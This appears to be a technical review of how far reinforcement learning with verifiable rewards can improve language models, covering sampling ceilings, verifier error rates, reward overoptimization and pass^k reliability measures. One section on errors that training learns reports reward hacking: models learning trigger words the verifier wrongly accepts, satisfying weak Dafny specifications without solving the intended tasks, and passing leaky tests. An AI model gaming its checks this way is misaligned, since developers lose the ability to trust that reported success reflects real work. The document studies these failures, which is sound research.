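Most apparent gains measured with few samples disappear on closer checking. Shan Yang compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, using eight samples per problem. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, only 3.5% still counted as gains after the problems were resampled or the solutions were read. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 grade-school problems that a base model got wrong when always choosing the most likely token, but got right after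 training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

Part of the gain remains when the base model gets more samples. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested image generators on 398 prompts, with up to 128 tries per prompt. The trained model alone succeeded on 20 prompts, and the base model alone on three to five, depending on the labeling rules. Given 1,024 tries, the base model succeeded on 10 of the 20. Most of the remaining 10 combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The base model may have succeeded on some of these too, because people checked only the images that automatic judges had accepted.

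*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger gap in writing formal specifications for programs. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 33 of 300 problems that its starting model did not, while the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. The trained model's lead was still shrinking, from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, and nobody has yet tried the 33 problems with more samples.

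About 30,000 failed samples on one problem would rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Spreading the samples over the 33 problems, about 1,000 for each, would test whether their average rate is that high, though a few problems could still exceed it. But a defender could always propose a lower rate.

Researchers could also calculate the base model's success rate instead of sampling until it succeeds. Wang and colleagues used puzzles of at most five steps. In similar puzzles, researchers could measure the success rate on each step separately, then build problems so long that the product of these rates is tiny. At 0.90 per step, the base model would solve a 200-step problem about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If training on single steps raised the rate per step to 0.99, the model would solve the problem 13% of the time, which would refute the ceiling claim for any realistic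 number of samples. The researchers would have to check that errors on different steps are independent and do not cancel out.

For ordinary problems, one can draw responses y from the trained model π and average

v(y) π₀(y) / π(y),

where v(y) is the verifier's score and π₀ is the base model. With enough responses, this average approaches the base model's success rate, even if the base model itself never produces a correct answer in practice. The weakness is that the trained model may rarely write the kinds of solution the base model would have used, in which case the estimate will usually be too low.

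Even if the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, search on that problem is unlikely to explain why the trained model solves it. In a run of 20 epochs with eight rollouts each, a training problem gets 160 attempts, and at that rate the chance that any of them succeeds is 1.6%. A test problem gets no attempts during training, so if the trained model solves it regularly, the improvement must have come from practice on other problems.

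## How far can training go when the verifier makes mistakes?

A verifier can reject correct responses and accept wrong ones. Suppose it accepts a correct response with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, it produces accepted correct responses at a rate of pt and accepted wrong ones at a rate of (1 − p)f. The share of accepted responses that are correct, known as the verifier's precision, is

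pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Equivalently, the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct response by t/f. With t = 1, the precision is:

| Base success rate p | f = 0.01 | f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Drawing more samples can't raise these numbers. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.01, best-of-100 gives a correct answer about 44% of the time, and unlimited sampling raises this only to 50%. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response, the KL-penalized optimum has the same ceiling, because it approaches the filtered model, whose accuracy equals the verifier's precision.

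Wrongly rejecting correct responses is less harmful. With f = 0, every accepted response is correct whatever t is, and t = 0.5 only doubles the number of draws needed.

Precision measured on easy problems is a poor guide to precision on hard ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports a precision of at least 0.99 for rule-based mathematics checkers. If the model being checked was right half the time, a precision of 0.99 implies t/f ≈ 99. With the same error rates, the precision on a problem with p = 0.01 would be 0.50.

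### Falling below the ceiling

A trained model reaches the ceiling only if training preserves the ratio of correct to wrong responses among those the verifier accepts. Without a KL penalty, training favors whichever accepted response is most common. Suppose a model has ten correct solutions to a problem, each with probability 0.001, and one wrong response with probability 0.0099 that the verifier always accepts. The precision is 0.50, but the wrong response is almost ten times as likely as any one correct solution. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves for an idealized version of GRPO that the initially most common correct response eventually gets all the probability. If the reward depends only on the verifier's verdict, an accepted wrong response is rewarded the same as a correct one, so the same dynamics would bring accuracy on this problem to zero.

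Shared weights can make this worse, because a phrase that fools the verifier may earn a reward on every problem, while a correct solution usually earns one on a single problem. Training can find such phrases the same way it finds solutions. A loophole that appears in one of 10,000 responses will turn up about 100 times in a million, and on hard problems those may be the only responses the verifier accepts.

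### Over-optimizing a reward model

Researchers first measured this kind of failure with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

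The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

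Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

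Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the expected gold score. When the gold score and noise have equal variance, the expected gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. The gold score falls only if the noise has a different distribution or the proxy makes systematic errors.

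Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model where gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and s is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the bound, and it does so very slowly. With s = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by 38%. The predicted form fitted their experiments closely, both for best-of-n and for tilting the policy.

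### Resampling code against imperfect tests

A program can pass a finite set of tests and still fail on other inputs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, as verifiers, then checked the accepted programs with much larger test sets. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, as the formula predicts for a smaller p. For some models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling against these tests could bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

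They also considered the case where a wrong program does harm. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −4, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only when the precision is above 0.8. At t = 1 and f = 0.01, p must be at least about 0.04. With these values for correct and wrong programs, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even ignoring the compute used. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and an accepted program is more likely to be wrong on the hard ones that remain.

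The larger test sets make mistakes too. According to Gupta and Joshi, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a false acceptance rate of 15.3% for the original MBPP tests, but inspection showed that only about half of the programs counted as wrong were actually wrong. It is unclear whether the 15.3% is a share of all programs or only of those that fail the larger test set. Either way, Stroebl and colleagues may have overstated the gap on MBPP.

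Gupta and Joshi also cite a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests. This figure is the share of tasks with a loophole that a determined search can find, so it doesn't give f for ordinary attempts. Rule-based mathematics checkers more often reject correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. But these checkers can also accept wrong answers predictably, as one did with answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

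### Errors that average out

The ceiling assumes that the verdict on a response is fixed. Suppose that the verifier instead makes a fresh random error each time it checks. Best-of-n has the same ceiling as before if it checks each response once, but training does not. Over many rollouts, a correct response earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns f. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by

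e^((t − f)/β),

which has no upper limit as β shrinks. With p = 0.01, t = 1, f = 0.01 and 1/β = 10, the optimum is correct 99.5% of the time, while best-of-n can't exceed 50%. Repeated filtering shows the same difference. If a model learned the accepted distribution exactly, its accuracy would be 50% after one round and 99% after a second round with fresh errors. With fixed errors, the second round would remove nothing.

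Errors can also average out when the verifier repeats the same mistake every time it sees a given response, as long as the mistakes follow no pattern that the network can learn. Correct reasoning then earns more reward than wrong reasoning across many problems, even though some verdicts are wrong.

Rad and colleagues work out how random errors affect the speed of learning. In their model of GRPO, the success rate changes at a rate proportional to

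(J/s) · p²(1 − p)², with J = t − f,

where s is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. If J is positive, the success rate approaches 1, and noise affects "rate, not fate". If J is zero, there is no systematic improvement, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, learning is about 1.4 times slower than with a perfect verifier at p = 0.5, but 4.4 times slower at p = 0.01. Random errors therefore do the most harm on hard problems.

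Gupta and Joshi's experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the predicted reversal around J = 0. But training runs are finite, so slower learning means lower final accuracy. At J = 0.3, they report final accuracies of 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% for clean rewards.

A test described in the same survey reversed every reward on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, while clean rewards gave 75.9%. The reversed questions rewarded only wrong answers, so training on the other 60% must have outweighed their effect through the shared weights. At 50% the model did not learn, as the theory predicts. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, even though J was still 0.4. The Qwen result also calls for caution, because in another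 study random rewards raised the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on the same benchmark, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the algorithm can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections and test them with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The backward correction replaces the reward r with

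(r − f)/(t − f).

An accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, which average to 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's standardization would cancel this adjustment, so the rewards are not standardized afterwards. The forward correction needs only t. It gives accepted responses a weight of 1 − t = 0.2 and rejected ones −t = −0.8. The weights average to zero for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average the model learns only from its wrong answers.

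They also tried the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. A small language model rechecked some of the rejected responses, which provided a running estimate of t. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in percent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
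| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with second opinions | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Second opinions and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. Some of this gain may come from giving accepted responses less weight than rejected ones, rather than from accounting for verifier errors. Zhu and colleagues weighted responses similarly with a verifier they treated as reliable, and their results also improved. Training with the judge worked less well than training with the rule-based checker on all four models, and it left Llama less accurate than before training.

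In another experiment, the verifier rejected 45% of correct answers in some formats but only 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training lowered the smallest Qwen model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The theory of Rad and colleagues doesn't predict this fall, since the verifier was still more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one in every format. With the forward correction, accuracy rose to 31.9%.

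### Errors that training learns

Averaging does not help when the model can learn what triggers a false acceptance. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment on arithmetic tasks, the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. When the verifier instead accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not become common in the model's responses. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger earned. In a separate study, a language-model judge tended to approve responses that began like a chain of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

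Formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program meets a written specification, has the same weakness if the specification is incomplete. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to satisfy weak specifications without solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Tan changed both the tasks and the training method, so we can't compare the two gains to work out how much of the first came from exploiting weak specifications.

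Not every systematic error leads to this outcome. In the MBPP study, leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. Exploiting a hole in one problem's tests may teach the model nothing it can use on another problem.

Once a model has learned a trigger, occasional access to a perfect verifier may not be enough. In the arithmetic experiments, using one every ten steps made a permanent stall temporary. Preventing collapse required using the perfect verifier every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Repairing the verifier raises the ceiling. In the MBPP study, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false acceptances. On a problem with p = 0.01 and t = 1, halving f from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the ceiling from 50% to 67%.

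## What reliability ceilings does the view predict, and are they observed?

Suppose that the verifier makes no mistakes. Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. If outcome-reward training amortizes best-of-n, the following should be true even with a perfect verifier:

- A trained model's average reliability cannot exceed its base model's coverage.
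- For a user who samples repeatedly, each further nine on a problem costs the same number of samples.
- For a developer who trains the model instead, each further nine costs more than the last, because failures to learn from become rare.
- The failures that remain after training tend to repeat, so retrying helps less.

### Coverage as a cap

The filtered model always solves a problem if the base model's success rate p on it is above zero, and never solves the others. Its average reliability is therefore the share of problems with p above zero. As with the ceiling claim, this cap is usable only with a sampling budget, such as 128 samples per problem.

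*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind for a model that writes plans for physical tasks. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed 85.4% of attempts on one set of tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, it passed every time on 61% of the tasks, sometimes on 36% and never on 3%. Pass@10, the share of tasks passed at least once in ten attempts, was therefore 97%, and the paper counts the 11.6-point difference as reliability that training could recover. The true ceiling may be higher than 97%, because a model with a 10% chance of passing a task would still fail all ten attempts 35% of the time.

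Measuring how close training comes to such a cap requires pass@1 after training and pass@k before it. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report both in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. They trained the model for 200 steps with PPO or GRPO and averaged the results over five runs.

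| Training | Sokoban pass@1 (%) | Sokoban pass@128 (%) | FrozenLake pass@1 (%) | FrozenLake pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |

The base model could solve 76.6% of the Sokoban tasks within 128 samples, so the view caps first-attempt accuracy after training at 76.6%. The PPO model solved 46.5% at the first attempt and only 55.0% within 128 attempts. The trained models stayed under the cap, but the cap predicted their accuracy poorly because they also stopped solving some tasks that the base model sometimes solved.

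Training can also raise reliability above a cap based on 128 samples. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compares 15 training recipes on artificial logic tasks. On analogy tasks, the model before reinforcement learning solved about 10% with one sample and 65% with 128. After training with almost any of the recipes, it solved about 85% with one sample. The trained models' average reliability was about 20 points higher than the base model's coverage at 128 samples, although more samples from the base model might have narrowed the gap.

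*KARL* tests more directly whether a success rate of zero stays at zero after training. The researchers trained the model only on prompts it had initially solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. After training, it solved 37.2% of the prompts it had previously failed in all 16 attempts at least once in 16 new attempts. It would probably have solved some of these on a second set of attempts without any training, but any real improvement came from training on other prompts, which the cap doesn't account for.

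### What another nine costs

To reach m nines on a single problem, a user must bring the chance that all n samples fail, (1 − p)^n, down to 10^(−m). This takes

n = m · log(10) / −log(1 − p)

samples. At p = 0.10 this gives 22 samples for 90%, 44 for 99% and 66 for 99.9%. Each nine costs about 22 samples, provided that a perfect verifier picks out the success.

Each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of extra samples on a single problem, but not on average across a benchmark. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that n samples all fail is then 1/(n + 1), so 90% takes 9 samples, 99% takes 99 and 99.9% takes 999. Easy problems are solved within a few samples, and the remaining failures come from increasingly hard ones. This effect was large on FrozenLake, where the base model's average success rate was 26.3%. If every task had that success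 rate, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 90%, but the base model had reached only 89.1% after 128.

Training has a different difficulty. GRPO learns only from groups that contain both a success and a failure. For a group of eight, the probability of such a mixed group is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight is useful, meaning it contains both a success and a failure, is 99% at p = 0.5, 7.7% at p = 0.99 and 0.8% at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, dividing the failure rate by ten makes useful groups about ten times rarer. Larger groups do not solve the problem, because it takes 1/(1 − p) rollouts on average to see one failure, which is 100 at p = 0.99 and 1,000 at p = 0.999.

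A simple model shows how this affects the number of training steps needed to cut the failure rate tenfold. Let ε be the failure rate on a problem that has its own adjustable logit. When ε is small, a fraction of about 8ε of the groups contain a failure, and each of these groups raises the logit by roughly the same amount. But a fixed increase in the logit lowers ε only in proportion to ε. The failure rate therefore falls at a rate proportional to ε², so 1/ε grows linearly with the number of steps. Going from 90% to 99% reliability raises 1/ε by 90, and going from 99% to 99.9% raises it by 900, so the second improvement takes ten times as many steps. With repeated sampling, the second improvement takes only 22 more samples if each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.10.

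In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show a related result for two variants of GRPO. If rewards are uncorrelated with gradient size, the variance of a prompt's contribution to the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate. This variance is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, and about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999. Their method predicts each prompt's success rate before sampling and gives more rollouts to prompts with higher predicted variance. They report better results than with equal allocation, and cite earlier work in which removing problems with accuracy near 0 or 1 improved training.

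These methods make sense for a developer who wants the highest average accuracy for a given amount of compute. But they take rollouts away from problems the model solves 99% of the time, even though those problems need far more rollouts to reach 99.9%.

The fading signal does not explain every plateau. In Chen and colleagues' study of overtraining, accuracy on a separate test set stopped improving at about 72% after five passes through the training problems, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%. The model was still learning from its rollouts, but the gains no longer carried over to new problems.

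A direct test of whether improvement slows as reliability rises would track the success rate on individual problems from 90% to 99.9% and count the training steps. There appears to be no such test yet, and it would need many attempts per problem. A model that succeeds 128 times out of 128 could still have a true success rate as low as 97.7%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of at least 99.9% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

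### Failures that repeat

Average accuracy does not show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. Two agents could both succeed on 90% of attempts, the first with a 90% chance on every task and the second by always succeeding on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest. The chance of eight successes in eight attempts at a random task is 0.9^8 = 0.43 for the first agent and 0.90 for the second. If both may retry once after a failure, the first reaches 99% and the second stays at 90%.

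The amortization account implies that training moves a model toward the second agent, because the filtered model either always or never solves a given task. Yang found locked problems, on which a trained model settles on one wrong answer. These would move the model further in the same direction.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the measure that distinguishes the two agents. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of sets of k attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database. An attempt succeeds if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer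 the required information.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop's tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if the model had succeeded equally often on every task, and 61% if it had solved each task either always or never. So its failures were already partly concentrated on particular tasks, but we can't tell from these figures how much reinforcement learning contributed to that.

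For that, we need the same measurements before and after training. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, report them for a 4-billion-parameter model on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They trained it once on a general set of artificial tasks, and once with SENTINEL, which creates new tasks from the model's own failures. The last column gives the chance that a retry works after a failed attempt. It is calculated from the first two columns by dividing pass^1 − pass^2, the chance that one attempt fails and the next succeeds, by the failure rate, 1 − pass^1.

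| Training | pass^1 (%) | pass^2 (%) | pass^3 (%) | Chance that a retry succeeds after a failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 44 |
| General tasks | 69.0 | 55.6 | 47.4 | 43 |
| SENTINEL | 74.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 57 |

Both kinds of training made the agent more reliable, but neither clearly made its failures more systematic. Retrying helped about as much after general training as before, and more after SENTINEL. The evidence is weak because Wang and colleagues give no margins of error. If SENTINEL's true pass^2 were three points higher, a retry would have a 45% chance of success, almost the same as before training.

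*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1. In the table this ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.69 after general training and to 0.68 after SENTINEL. But the ratio also rises when an agent's overall success rate improves. An agent that succeeds equally often on every task has a ratio of 0.36 at a success rate of 60%, and 0.81 at 90%. The chance that a retry succeeds is a better test of whether failures repeat.

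The games used by Oh and colleagues fit the prediction much better. In Sokoban, 127 more attempts recovered 70% of first-attempt failures for the untrained model, but only 16% for the PPO model and 30% for the GRPO model. In FrozenLake, the share fell from 85% to 29% with PPO and 39% with GRPO. The effect was even stronger on the analogy tasks, where models trained with almost every recipe solved about 85% of the tasks however many samples they drew.

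Oh and colleagues also compared 14 public base models with their finished versions. For Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, they made 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online store:

| Result in 128 attempts | Base model (% of tasks) | Finished model (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6 | 30.0 |
| Never solved | 12.4 | 44.0 |

Most tasks moved out of the middle, and more ended up at zero than at 100%. This is one of the most extreme cases in the study, and the change cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the finished model had other training too. The test conditions also differed. The base model had extra instructions and a more forgiving interface for tool calls, and the finished model ran with extended reasoning switched off.

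Other agents became more reliable without this kind of loss. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 507 business tasks in five areas. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the area, and pass^k also improved. Average pass@20 hardly changed, although the model did better on 291 tasks and worse on 126. Many of these per-task changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

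KARL's trained model succeeded in all 16 attempts on a third of the prompts that the starting model had solved only sometimes. It failed at least once on 6.4% of the prompts that the starting model had always solved, but still solved each of them at least once.

One possible reason for the difference is that customer-service tasks change from one attempt to the next. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so each attempt is a new conversation, and even an agent that always reacted the same way could succeed once and fail the next time. A Sokoban puzzle stays the same, so a model that has settled on a wrong first move will probably repeat it.

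Commercial agents also often solve a task on some runs and fail it on others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They measured outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task would score 0.64, and one that either always or never succeeds on each task would score 1. They found low consistency in all 15 models and only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months, despite large gains in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

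Developers had trained many of these models extensively with reinforcement learning, so their low consistency counts against the claim that such training makes failures fully systematic. The low consistency does not show what the training changed, because the models also differ in size, data and design.

### What time horizons can and cannot show

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. An agent's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, but this gap is not necessarily a sign of a reliability ceiling.

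A large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons appears even if failures are random. If an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon is log(0.8)/log(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times its 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would then have an 80% success rate on tasks of about 3 hours and 13 minutes. A wider gap could mean that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, or that the agent always fails at some kinds of task. Because a horizon averages over tasks, it doesn't show whether an agent fails every time on one task in five or a fifth of the time on any task.

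Such gaps also do not show what training caused. Measuring the effect of training would require both horizons for the same model immediately before and after reinforcement learning, and no such comparison appears to have been published.

### Ways around the ceilings

New tasks can restore a fading training signal by making rare failures common. Suppose 2% of requests to a shop's agent involve similar products, and the agent confuses them half the time, so this confusion causes failures on 1% of all requests. A group of eight rollouts on a typical request will rarely contain a failure, but a group on a request with similar products will contain at least one success and one failure 99% of the time.

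After every 12 batches of rollouts, SENTINEL has a language model read some of the failed attempts and describe the errors they have in common. It then writes up to ten new tasks that provoke those errors. To ensure each task has a solution, it first carries out a series of actions in the simulated shop and then writes a request that calls for them. SENTINEL helped even when the model being trained was already fairly strong. After supervised fine-tuning, the model succeeded on 74.3% of attempts. Reinforcement learning on general tasks lowered this to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%.

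Hints help on problems that the model almost never solves. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.1, the chance that a group of eight samples contains a success rises from 0.8% to 57%. *POPE* (2026) gives the model privileged information while it explores hard reasoning problems. STaR's rationalization did something similar by showing the model the answer. Both methods work only if what the model learns with the hint carries over to solving problems without it. If it does, the base model's coverage without hints is no longer the relevant cap.

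A developer can also change the sampling temperature during training. Oh and colleagues raised it on tasks that the model kept failing and lowered it on tasks it had mastered. With PPO on Sokoban, this increased pass@1 from 46.5% to 61.1% and pass@128 from 55.0% to 69.7%, still below the untrained model's 76.6%. Lower temperatures on mastered tasks probably make failures there even rarer during training, so this method is better suited to recovering coverage than to raising reliability from, say, 99% to 99.9%.

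Partial-credit rewards let a model learn from groups in which every rollout has the same final result. On hard tasks, they distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which determined whether the programming experiments of Bagirov and colleagues succeeded. On easy tasks, they can give two successful attempts different rewards. SENTINEL, for example, subtracts 0.5 if the agent changes a customer's records without first checking who the customer is, and 0.15 each time it repeats the same action. Whether this adds another nine of reliability depends on whether the penalized behavior causes failures. SENTINEL's penalty for long answers may only make successful answers shorter.

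Self-correction could change how much training reliability requires, because a model that checks its work and tries again performs a search within a single response. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, notices 80% of its errors, never rejects a correct answer, and makes an independent new try after each error it notices. If it continues until it finds no error, its final answer is wrong 2.2% of the time. If it notices 99% of its errors, its final answer is wrong only 0.1% of the time. Training would then only need to teach the model to check and retry, without making its first try almost perfect. But the gain disappears if each new try repeats the same mistake, as it would in a model with systematic failures.

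Whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to change course after a failure depends partly on how often the model already does so successfully. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this in a small artificial world where an agent must switch to a new action after its own failures. When the expected number of rollout groups containing a success with the new action was below a threshold, training reinforced the old habit. Above the threshold, the agent learned to switch and applied the new behavior to other rules. The researchers tested only GRPO and could not yet repeat the experiment with a pretrained language model, because the one they tried did not play whole games reliably.

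Agents that gather information as they go can gain something similar. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* found that the trained model pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew on tasks that required several searches in sequence, each building on the last. On simpler tasks, training mostly made the agent more reliable at what it could already do.
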